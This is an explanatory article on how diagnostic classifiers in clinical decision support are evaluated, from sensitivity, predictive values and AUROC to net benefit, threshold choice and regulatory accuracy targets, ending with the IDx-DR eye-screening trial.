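# Clinical decision support: how reliable a diagnostic classifier must be, and how that is tested and regulated

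## What diagnostic software does, and how its errors are counted

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for a decision about care, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a vaccination is due. Diagnostic CDS uses information about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory results or a scan, to suggest what may be wrong. Some systems return a ranked list of possible diagnoses, as the 2026 review *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes. Others answer a single question, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot in the lung. These single-question systems are classifiers, models that assign a patient or image to a category, usually by turning a score into "flag" or "do not flag". *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) reports that hospitals now commonly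 run CDS through the electronic medical record, so suggestions appear on the screen where the doctor already works.

The earliest diagnostic programs used rules that people wrote. In the early 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, which used such rules to identify the bacteria behind a severe infection and recommend an antibiotic. A group in Pittsburgh tried to capture the skill of one physician, Jack Myers, in the program INTERNIST-I. Image software reached the market in the early 2000s. It marked regions of a mammogram for the radiologist to inspect, without judging how suspicious they were, and it marked too many harmless ones, according to a history of the field by the Berlin mammography company Vara. About ten years ago developers turned to deep learning, in which a network learns from large numbers of labelled images, and the products began to attach a level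 of suspicion to each finding. The newest software writes text. Language models can suggest diagnoses from a written case description. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave "breakthrough" status to a tool from the company Aidoc that drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). This status speeds up review but is not permission to sell.

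### Four roles

The consequences of an error depend on the software's role in diagnosis. A diagnostic classifier can sort the queue of cases, act as a second reader, raise an alert, or decide without a doctor.

Emergency departments mostly deal with scans in order of arrival. Aidoc sells software that examines CT scans of the body as they come in and moves those with a suspected emergency up the radiologist's list. The FDA cleared the current version in January 2026, and it now covers 14 conditions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears 11 new indications for Aidoc's triage solution*. The FDA defines this type of software as giving no information from its image analysis beyond triage and notification. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a patient whose emergency the software misses waits in the ordinary queue while other scans move ahead. *Agentic artificial intelligence in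 radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only sent a notification.

A second reader looks at a case that a doctor also reads. European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. Vara's software has a "safety net" that prompts another look when the radiologist passes an examination as normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, according to the vendor's description in Grand Challenge's product catalogue entry, *Vara*. Mugglehead reported that a separate clearance let the software replace one of the two human readers. When software acts as a second reader, the most dangerous errors are cancers that both it and the radiologist miss.

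Some diagnostic software sends clinicians alerts they did not request. Epic Systems, which makes electronic medical records, supplies hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score crosses a threshold the hospital has set. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 731 US hospitals used the model's second version by August 2025. A false alarm interrupts staff during other work, and one patient can set off many false alarms.

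LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, reads photographs of the retina in adults with diabetes and reports, without a doctor's involvement, whether they show more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can end in blindness. According to its maker, Digital Diagnostics, it was the first system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without physician input (*LumineticsCore*). Norman (2024) found AI eye exams of this kind in use at a drug-treatment provider in Southern California, with no doctor present. Digital Diagnostics warns that the result does not replace a full eye exam and that anyone with blurred vision should go straight to an eye doctor. In September 2026, Vara obtained the first European certificate for software that reports a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The certificate covers organised screening only, and at least one radiologist still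 reads every examination that the software does not class as clearly normal (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). When such software misses a case, no one can notice the error until the patient develops symptoms or comes back for the next screen.

Vara now offers a single product for decision support, independent second reading and autonomous triage. An accuracy figure for the product therefore means little unless the reader knows which use it describes.

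### From a score to a flag

In each of these roles, the classifier gives each patient a score or probability, and the software flags the patient if that number is at or above a threshold. People with the disease tend to score higher than people without it, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. A small early tumour can look much like normal tissue, and a harmless cyst can look like a tumour.

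Lowering the threshold detects more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold doesn't change the scores, so it can only trade one kind of error for the other. Reducing both at once requires a better classifier or better information about the patient.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that where to put the threshold is a medical question, because it depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Their example, ADNEX, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps clinicians choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable, and the usual choice is 10%. Among 894 women with a tumour, 434 of whom had cancer,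 ADNEX at the 10% threshold flagged 414 of the cancers, missed 20 and raised 164 false alarms.

### The table of right and wrong results

Suppose a screening programme tests 100,000 people, of whom 800 (0.8%) have the disease, which are realistic numbers. Each person either has the disease or does not, according to a reference standard (the method taken as the truth, such as biopsy plus follow-up). The software either flags that person or does not, so there are four possible results.

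| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 640 found | 1,488 false alarms | 2,128 |
| Not flagged | 160 missed cases | 97,712 rightly cleared | 97,872 |
| Total | 800 | 99,200 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the disease, here 0.8%. The table's columns give two more measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 640 of 800, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 97,712 of 99,200, or 98.5%.

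The rows give two other measures. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 640 of 2,128, or about 30%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of people not flagged who are free of it, here 97,712 of 97,872, or 99.8%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity start from the true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the result comes in. A doctor seeing a flagged patient therefore needs the PPV. In this programme, about seven in ten flagged patients are healthy, even though the software correctly clears 98.5% of healthy people. The healthy outnumber the sick by 124 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

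The same table shows the effect of moving the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 90% and reduced specificity to 95%. The programme would find 720 cases and miss 80, half as many as before. False alarms would rise from 1,488 to 4,960, and PPV would fall to about 13%. The programme would raise about 43 more false alarms for each additional case it found.

### The same test in a different population

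Now move the software, at its original setting, to a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. Of 100,000 such patients 20,000 are sick, and the software finds 16,000 of them. Of the 80,000 healthy ones it flags 1,200. PPV is 16,000 out of 17,200, or about 93%. Sensitivity and specificity have not moved, yet a flag that was wrong seven times in ten is now right more than nine times in ten. In symbols:

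PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Positive predictive value (PPV) depends on both the test and the population, because prevalence appears in both terms of its denominator. As prevalence rises, PPV rises but negative results become less reliable. About one in 600 people with a negative result in the screening programme has the disease, compared with about one in 21 in the clinic.

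Fierce Healthcare reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% for the 11 conditions that Aidoc added in 2026. By the formula, if one scan in a hundred showed a given condition, software with those figures would have a PPV of about 33%, so about two flags in three would be false. That may be acceptable for sorting a queue, since a false flag only sends a scan to the radiologist early.

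The clinic calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every population, and often they are not. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area, using the same threshold for everyone. Sensitivity was 35% and specificity 99% among patients under 34, compared with 67% and 68% among those over 69. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%), so PPV would have been much higher there if sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups. It was actually lower, 14% against 23%, because the model flagged so many older patients who did not have sepsis. Populations differ in prevalence and also in their mix of patients, including how ill those without the target condition are with other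 things.

### Why accuracy and AUROC are not enough

Accuracy in the strict sense is the share of all results that are right. In the screening programme it is 640 plus 97,712 out of 100,000, or 98.4%. A program that flagged nobody would be right about all 99,200 healthy people and would score 99.2%, higher than the real software, while missing every case of the disease. For a rare disease, accuracy mostly measures how rare the disease is. It also counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, though in medicine they are seldom equally serious.

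Researchers more often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The programme's table describes a single threshold, so it gives one point on the curve but not the AUROC. If the AUROC were 0.95, an average of 5% of healthy people would score higher than a given sick person. In this programme, that is 4,960 of the 99,200 healthy people, compared with only 800 sick people in total.

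Some researchers conclude that AUROC misleads when a disease is rare, and prefer the area under a curve that plots PPV against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They argue that AUROC measures ranking, as it should, while the proposed substitute depends on prevalence and ignores the healthy people whom the test correctly clears. They also insist that no AUROC value makes a model useful. ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold and the model would miss every cancer. Ranking does not reflect whether the stated probabilities are accurate, which threshold is chosen, or how much harm each kind of error does.

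AUROC and PPV gave conflicting results in a study of 227,091 hospital visits by Wong and colleagues. Wong and colleagues set the threshold separately in each of four US health systems so that Epic's model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
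| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, where it had its highest AUROC, but an alert was more likely to be right in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Score thresholds also differed between sites, with a threshold of 14 in Michigan equivalent to one of 37 at Emory.

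When software scores a patient repeatedly, its measured accuracy depends on what counts as a single test. Tuttle and colleagues analysed the same hospital visits in two ways. When they counted each visit once, by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that counting by visit makes the model look better, partly because it discards false alerts that come long before the sepsis, and partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner and have less time to set one off. Wong and colleagues saw a smaller drop in AUROC, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a twelve-hour window, in hospitals that, unlike the Boston hospitals, had tuned the model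 to their own patients. Even so, staff in those four hospital systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next twelve hours.

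## Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

Whether 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis is too many depends on how much harm a needless alert does compared with a late diagnosis. Both harms depend on the software's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the software is for, who uses it and on which patients.

### What each error leads to

In a screening programme, a missed case delays diagnosis until treatment may be harsher or less likely to work. A false alarm brings a healthy person back for more images and sometimes a biopsy. According to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, a European woman who attends breast screening every two years from age 50 to 69 has about a 20% chance of a false alarm and a 3% chance of a biopsy because of one. Six months after the recall, doctors had declared only 64% of women with a false alarm free of cancer.

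Findings differ on how long the distress from a false alarm lasts. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes two European studies in which women who had a false alarm still reported worse psychological effects after three years than women with a normal result. In a US study in the same review, the extra anxiety had gone within a year. A false alarm can also lead to a missed case, because some women stop attending screening. *The WISDOM Study*, a paper about a US trial of risk-based breast screening, reports that a single false alarm can cut attendance at later screens by 37%.

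When a sepsis alert misses a case, the patient may wait longer for antibiotics. A false alarm takes a nurse or doctor a few minutes to check and may lead to an unnecessary blood test or drug. One false alarm does little harm, but after dozens of them staff may start dismissing alerts unread, including correct ones, so the harm of each false alarm grows with the number that came before it.

Either error does less harm when the software only reorders a radiologist's list, because the radiologist still reads every scan. A false alarm makes other patients wait slightly longer. The harm of a missed emergency depends on the length of the queue, so missing a blood clot may do little harm in a ten-minute queue and serious harm in a four-hour one.

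### Overdiagnosis

Screening can also harm people when its result is correct. Overdiagnosis means finding real disease that would never have caused harm. Some tumours never progress, and others grow so slowly that the person dies of something else first. These people gain nothing from the diagnosis, and many of them go through surgery, radiotherapy or drug treatment because of it. Yet the biopsy confirms cancer, so the accuracy table includes them in the 640 cases found. *ESR Essentials*, the European breast imaging society's advice on screening, points out that doctors can never tell directly which cancers are overdiagnoses. Researchers therefore have to estimate the total by comparing screened with unscreened people, or by modelling how tumours grow.

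Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of breast cancer overdiagnosis*, projected that about one in seven screen-detected cancers is overdiagnosed among US women screened every two years from age 50 to 74. According to the review *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, a third of these overdiagnosed cancers would not have progressed, and in the other two thirds the woman would have died of another cause first. For England, Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues (2022), in *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme*, compared the screening histories of 57,493 women with breast cancer and 105,653 controls. They estimated that 9.5% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed, or 3.7% after allowing for the higher underlying risk of women who choose to attend. The English estimate is lower than the US one, but the confidence interval around the 3.7% runs from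 0.8% to 17.4%, so the two are compatible.

Published estimates vary much more than that, partly because researchers follow women for different lengths of time, divide by different totals, and disagree about whether to include ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 20% to 91% for DCIS alone. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* (2023) estimates that screening overdiagnoses 1.25 women for each breast cancer death it prevents by age 85, which is slightly less favourable to screening than most other estimates.

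*ESR Essentials* notes that slow-growing cancers more often have features, such as specks of calcium, that make them easier to see on a mammogram. Tuning a classifier for sensitivity may therefore raise its score partly through overdiagnosis, by detecting cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p, and a doctor must decide whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. If the doctor acts and the patient is healthy, the patient suffers the harm of a false alarm, F. If the doctor does nothing and the patient is sick, the patient suffers the harm of a missed case, M, meaning everything that acting would have gained. The expected harm of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected harm of not acting is p × M. Acting is better when

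p × M > (1 − p) × F

The threshold probability, pt, is the point where the two sides are equal. Rearranging gives

pt / (1 − pt) = F / M

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, F/M is 1/9 and the threshold pt is 10%. Of ten patients who each have a 10% risk, on average one is sick and nine are healthy, so acting on all ten does as much good as harm. A ratio of 19 to 1 gives a threshold of 5%, and 49 to 1 gives 2%. Only the ratio matters, so neither harm needs an absolute value. The rule does require accurate probabilities, which have to be checked separately.

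*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, set out this reasoning for doctors. It describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the higher one, the doctor treats without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two.

The ratio also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. For someone with a 10% risk, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. A programme's threshold should therefore change when treatment improves, even if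 the software stays the same.

### Net benefit and decision curves

The threshold rule covers one patient at a time. To judge a model across a whole population, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Its measure, net benefit, counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms after converting them into the same unit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

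TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of people tested. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, compare the calculation to working out a wine importer's profit. The importer buys in euros and sells in dollars, so needs an exchange rate to know whether the trade made money. F/M serves as the exchange rate in the net benefit calculation.

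In the screening programme of 100,000 people, the original threshold (setting A) finds 640 cases and raises 1,488 false alarms. A lower threshold (setting B) has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 96%, so it finds 704 cases and raises 3,968 false alarms. B finds 64 more cases than A but raises 2,480 more false alarms, or about 39 for each extra case.

At pt = 2%, one missed case is as bad as 49 false alarms. Per 100,000 people:

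- Setting A: 640 − 1,488 × 2/98 = 640 − 30 = 610
- Setting B: 704 − 3,968 × 2/98 = 704 − 81 = 623

B is better, and it is worth as much as a test that found 623 cases without a single false alarm. At pt = 5%, one missed case is as bad as only 19 false alarms:

- Setting A: 640 − 1,488 × 5/95 = 640 − 78 = 562
- Setting B: 704 − 3,968 × 5/95 = 704 − 209 = 495

Now A is better. The two settings tie at a threshold of about 2.5%, because B flags 2,544 people whom A does not, and 64 of them, or 2.5%, are sick. B is the right setting for anyone who thinks a 2.5% chance of disease is enough to justify a recall.

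A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. It also shows two strategies that need no test, acting on everyone and acting on no one, because a test is worth using only if it beats both. The table gives four points on the curves for the programme, in net cases found per 100,000 people.

| Threshold (pt) | False alarms as bad as one missed case | Setting A | Setting B | Recall everyone | Recall no one |
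|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 633 | 684 | 302 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 610 | 623 | −1,224 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 562 | 495 | −4,421 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 268 | −288 | −24,000 | 0 |

At a threshold of 20%, setting B does more harm than having no programme. Each row uses its own exchange rate, so comparisons make sense only along a row. On a plotted curve, that means comparing values vertically at one threshold, as *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* advises. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues warn against the common misuse of finding where on the curve the model does well and then recommending that threshold to patients. Researchers have to set the range of thresholds first, based on the harms of missed cases and false alarms, before they can use the curve to judge whether the model helps.

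Using a test to choose whom to biopsy can be worse than biopsying everyone. In a 2016 example from Vickers and colleagues, 100 men have a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker, and 25 of them have high-grade prostate cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 men and catches 22 of the cancers. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying all 100 men has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9 = 16.7, and biopsying only the men with a positive marker has a net benefit of 22 − 50/9 = 16.4. The marker spares 25 men a needless biopsy but misses three cancers, and because this threshold weighs one missed cancer the same as nine needless biopsies, using the marker is slightly worse. At a threshold of 20%, using the marker is better.

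Net benefit gives every detected case the same value, so overdiagnosis inflates it. Suppose 15% of the 64 extra cases that setting B finds are overdiagnoses, in line with the US estimate. About 54 people then benefit, and about 10 are treated unnecessarily. If each unnecessary treatment is as bad as 20 false alarms, B's advantage at the 2% threshold disappears. The formula also leaves out the burden of testing, which is small for software that reads an existing scan but not for a model that needs a new one. To account for this burden, Vickers and colleagues subtract a "test harm" from the net benefit. For someone who would do at most 30 magnetic resonance scans to find one cancer, even if the scan were perfect, the test harm is 1/30.

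### Weights that common practices assume

Researchers often choose a threshold by a statistical rule without mentioning harm, but any such rule still implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm. For example, choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy amounts to setting pt at 50%, so in the screening programme it would favour A over B.

A more popular rule maximises sensitivity plus specificity, or equivalently the Youden index (the sum minus one). Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that this rule implicitly sets the harm of a missed case relative to a false alarm at (1 − prevalence) to prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.8% that ratio is 124 to 1, so the rule selects setting B (88 + 96 = 184) over setting A (80 + 98.5 = 178.5), even for people whose threshold is 5%. In the specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have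 the disease, the ratio is only 4 to 1. Smits finds it hard to imagine that a cancer doctor would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because it is more common in men. He objects to using the rule by default, but accepts that it can suit a health system in which a positive screen leads only to a doctor's appointment.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, measured how much net benefit can be lost by choosing a cut-off with the Youden index. They used data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running US study of heart disease, to predict who would die of coronary heart disease within 30 years. About 30% did. The index set the cut-off at a risk of 31%, and the model worked well for people whose own threshold was close to that. As the threshold moved away from 31%, net benefit quickly dropped below that of treating everyone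 or treating no one.

Requiring a minimum sensitivity also means implicitly accepting some number of false alarms for each extra case found. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a team that insists on finding at least 90% of cancers. They argue that this has no basis in decision analysis, because the threshold it requires depends on specificity and prevalence. Suppose a programme requires at least 85%, which rules out setting A and allows setting B. In screening, moving from A to B adds 39 false alarms for each extra case found. In the clinic, it finds 1,600 more cases per 100,000 patients and adds 2,000 false alarms, or 1.25 per extra case.

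Hospitals sometimes limit the number of alerts for each true case. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a programme that shows the clinical team the number of alerts, the PPV and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and lets the team choose. One option is a "number needed to alert" of two or three, where three means two false alerts for each true one. Because this figure is an average over all alerts, it can hide how many false alarms come with the last few cases found. Setting B averages fewer than six false alarms per case found, but each extra case it finds compared with setting A adds 39 false alarms.

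### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to set the risk threshold is to ask a doctor who knows the procedure. Vickers and colleagues (2016) describe a urologist who would not want to do more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. He sets the lowest reasonable threshold at 5%, because that is about the rate of high-grade disease among all 70-year-olds and because roughly 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The plausible range is 5% to 20%, which treats one missed case as being as bad as 19 false alarms at the low end and 4 at the high end.

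Members of the public accept far more false alarms than that, at least when asked about deaths from breast cancer. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for the Canadian task force that issues screening advice, describes a survey of 479 US women in 2000. For each life saved over ten years, 80% would accept 100 or more false alarms, 63% 500 or more, and 37% 10,000 or more. About a fifth of the women were under 35, too young for routine screening. Many also knew little about the harms. Only 8% thought mammography could hurt a woman without breast cancer, and 94% doubted that some cancers never progress. After the researchers explained ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), 60% wanted to take it into account.

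These answers are in false alarms per life saved, but the threshold rule uses false alarms per case found, and finding a case usually does not save a life. Suppose screening prevents one death for every ten cancers it finds. Then accepting 500 false alarms per life saved means accepting 50 per cancer found, which gives a threshold of about 2% and makes setting B the better choice. Accepting 100 per life saved means accepting ten per cancer found, which gives a threshold of about 9% and makes setting A better. The assumed number of cancers found per death prevented therefore matters as much as the survey answer.

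The wording of the question also matters. The *Systematic review on women's values* includes a European survey of 1,018 women, over 60% of whom would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting a cancer. That is about seven false alarms per cancer, a much lower ratio than the US survey suggests. But the researchers chose that ratio, so the answers don't show the highest ratio the women would accept.

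Screening committees weigh harms more broadly. Wilson and Jungner's ten principles, written for the World Health Organization in 1968, require, among other things, an accepted treatment, a test acceptable to the population, and a cost in balance with overall medical spending. The UK National Screening Committee requires that the benefit to individuals outweighs the harms, including false positives and overdiagnosis. Neither list contains a ratio, so committees have to reach one through judgement and modelling, and the models' estimates can be very uncertain. Germany's decision to invite women up to age 75 for mammograms drew on the model in *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography*, which estimated that 49% to 57% of cases were overdiagnoses, most of them DCIS. Its developers expected that result to be the least certain in the study.

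Health economists measure harms on a common scale, the quality-adjusted life year, in which a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health as less. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, a study of the Norwegian programme, measures the loss from overdiagnosis as the harm of the treatment that follows it. A payer can then compare the cost of each year gained with what it is willing to spend. This analysis requires many more assumptions than net benefit, which needs only a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues (2019) suggest the fuller analysis when the decision curve gives no clear answer.

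### Who should choose

Vickers and colleagues (2016) think researchers can set the range for a study with doctors' help. They think patients should help decide about their own biopsies but need not be directly involved in setting the range, which already allows for people who dislike medical procedures. However, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, guidance in the medical journal *BMJ*, advises researchers to consult patient focus groups as well as clinical experts before the analysis. In the hospital programme described in the *Roadmap*, the clinical team picks the threshold, considering feasibility for staff as well as accuracy.

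Critics object that one ratio cannot fit every patient. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns of a return to paternalism, "computer knows best", in which software built to maximise life expectancy overrides a patient who cares more about avoiding pain. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes the same software as an opportunity, because its builders have to state values that doctors otherwise apply without stating them. Both can be true. Patients can challenge a written threshold in a way they can't challenge a doctor's habit, but only if they can find out what the threshold is.

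Patients disagree about this trade-off even when they are well informed, so no single threshold can satisfy all of them. In *Can you un-ring the bell?*, Canadian women looked at the same graphic of how many false alarms and needless biopsies it takes to prevent one death among women in their forties. One said she would go through all of it "for one mother to still be there". Another answered that the figures in the graphic were "real women with real lives" and that the stress had health effects of its own.

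Decision curves partly get around disagreement over the threshold. If a model has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, a hospital can adopt it without settling whose threshold is right. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to every woman or to none at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Because it reports a probability, a surgeon and patient can apply their own threshold. If the best choice changes within the range of reasonable thresholds, Vickers and colleagues (2019) conclude that the model's benefit is unproven, or that it helps only people with particular preferences. Their method also assumes that people act on the thresholds they state, and they concede that an anxious doctor may still recommend a biopsy at a low risk.

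The reply is weaker for a screening programme that uses a flag, because the software sorts people before anyone has asked what they want. Settings A and B tie at 2.5%, and reasonable people would choose figures above and below that. The programme must pick one setting, or run different settings for people who state different preferences, which would complicate its invitations and statistics. If it picks B, it should tell people that each extra cancer found means about 39 extra false alarms, so that those who think that is too many can decline the invitation.

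## Error-rate targets, and how many patients it takes to show they are met

Once a programme has weighed a missed case against a false alarm, it can turn the weights into a target, such as a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity. Diagnostic software has no general accuracy standard. Regulators, health agencies and manufacturers set targets for each use, and they differ even between products that do the same job. IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening system now sold as LumineticsCore, had to show a sensitivity above 75%. The goal for AEYE-DS, a competitor that screens for the same disease without a doctor, was 82%.

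### Targets in force

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) sets out the goals for IDx-DR. Most of the other American figures come from FDA clearance records, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes. *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), from the World Health Organization (WHO), replaced targets from 2014. For Britain, Primary Care Notebook's *Screening for diabetic retinopathy* summarises guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), a review for the UK National Screening Committee, compares AI graders with human ones.

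| Use and issuer | Target | Reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous eye exam, IDx-DR (maker, with FDA advice) | Sensitivity above 75%, specificity above 77.5% | Regulatory requirements and expected enrolment | Abràmoff and colleagues |
| Autonomous eye exam, AEYE-DS (FDA clearance, 2022) | Sensitivity above 82%, specificity above 87% | Fixed goals for this device | Innolitics |
| CT triage for blood clots in the lung (FDA clearance, 2025) | Sensitivity and specificity above 80% | One round figure for both; a radiologist still reads every scan | FDA |
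| Chest X-ray triage (FDA clearance) | AUROC above 0.95; lower confidence bounds for sensitivity and specificity above 85% | Fixed goals for this device | Innolitics |
| Mammogram triage, cmTriage (FDA clearance) | Sensitivity above 80%, specificity close to the benchmark median | Benchmarks for US mammography from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium | Innolitics |
| Tuberculosis screening with a single test (WHO, 2025) | At least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity; ideally 95% for both | Model of the whole screening sequence | WHO |
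| Diabetic-eye screening (NICE) | Sensitivity at least 80%, specificity at least 95%, technical failures at most 5% | Consensus of British clinicians in the mid-1990s | Primary Care Notebook |
| AI as first grader in UK eye screening (review for the committee) | Sensitivity no lower than the human first grader's, with no bias by age or ethnicity | The software would take over that grader's work | UK National Screening Committee |

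WHO calculated its figures for a sequence in which people who screen positive for tuberculosis go on to a more expensive confirmatory test. Its modellers wanted the whole sequence to find at least 60% of cases. They also wanted about 5% of the people sent for confirmation to have the disease, because researchers have evaluated the confirmatory tests in groups with about that prevalence. Among 1,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, a screening test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags nine of the ten cases and 198 people without the disease, so about 4% of those flagged have tuberculosis, close to the 5% aim. At a prevalence of 0.25%, the same test would give about 1%, which is why the ideal test for low-prevalence areas needs a specificity of 95%.

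WHO would also accept a sensitivity of only 60% from a cheap, portable test with 98% specificity, if it reached people whom existing services don't. *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025) describes similar modelling for diagnostic tests, in which easy access made up for lower accuracy. A test with 60% sensitivity that reaches 90% of the population detects 54% of all cases, while one with 90% sensitivity that reaches half the population detects 45%. WHO calls its criteria "indicative rather than absolute" for reasons like this.

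IDx-DR's specificity in its main eye-screening trial was 90.7%, which easily met the American goal but would fall short of NICE's 95%. The NHS also holds its eye-screening services to standards that don't concern diagnostic accuracy. The *NHS diabetic eye screening pathway standards*, in force since October 2024, include the share of newly notified patients offered an appointment within 89 days.

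### The IDx-DR trial

Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. IDx, the company Abràmoff founded, wanted to offer the exam in family doctors' offices. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy and no eye symptoms. IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design and endpoints. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx from accessing it or the results until the data were final.

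Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course. They then took two pictures of each eye, and the software checked whether the quality was good enough. After three failed attempts, the staff widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. About a quarter of patients needed the drops.

For the reference standard, a certified photographer then took stereoscopic photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye had swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina, or more than mild retinopathy.

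Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough patients with the disease. These recruits made up 319 of the 819 patients in the final analysis, and 101 of the 198 who had the disease. The software flagged 173 of those 198. Its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). It cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease, and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) after adjustment for the extra high-risk recruits. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose retinopathy threatened their sight.

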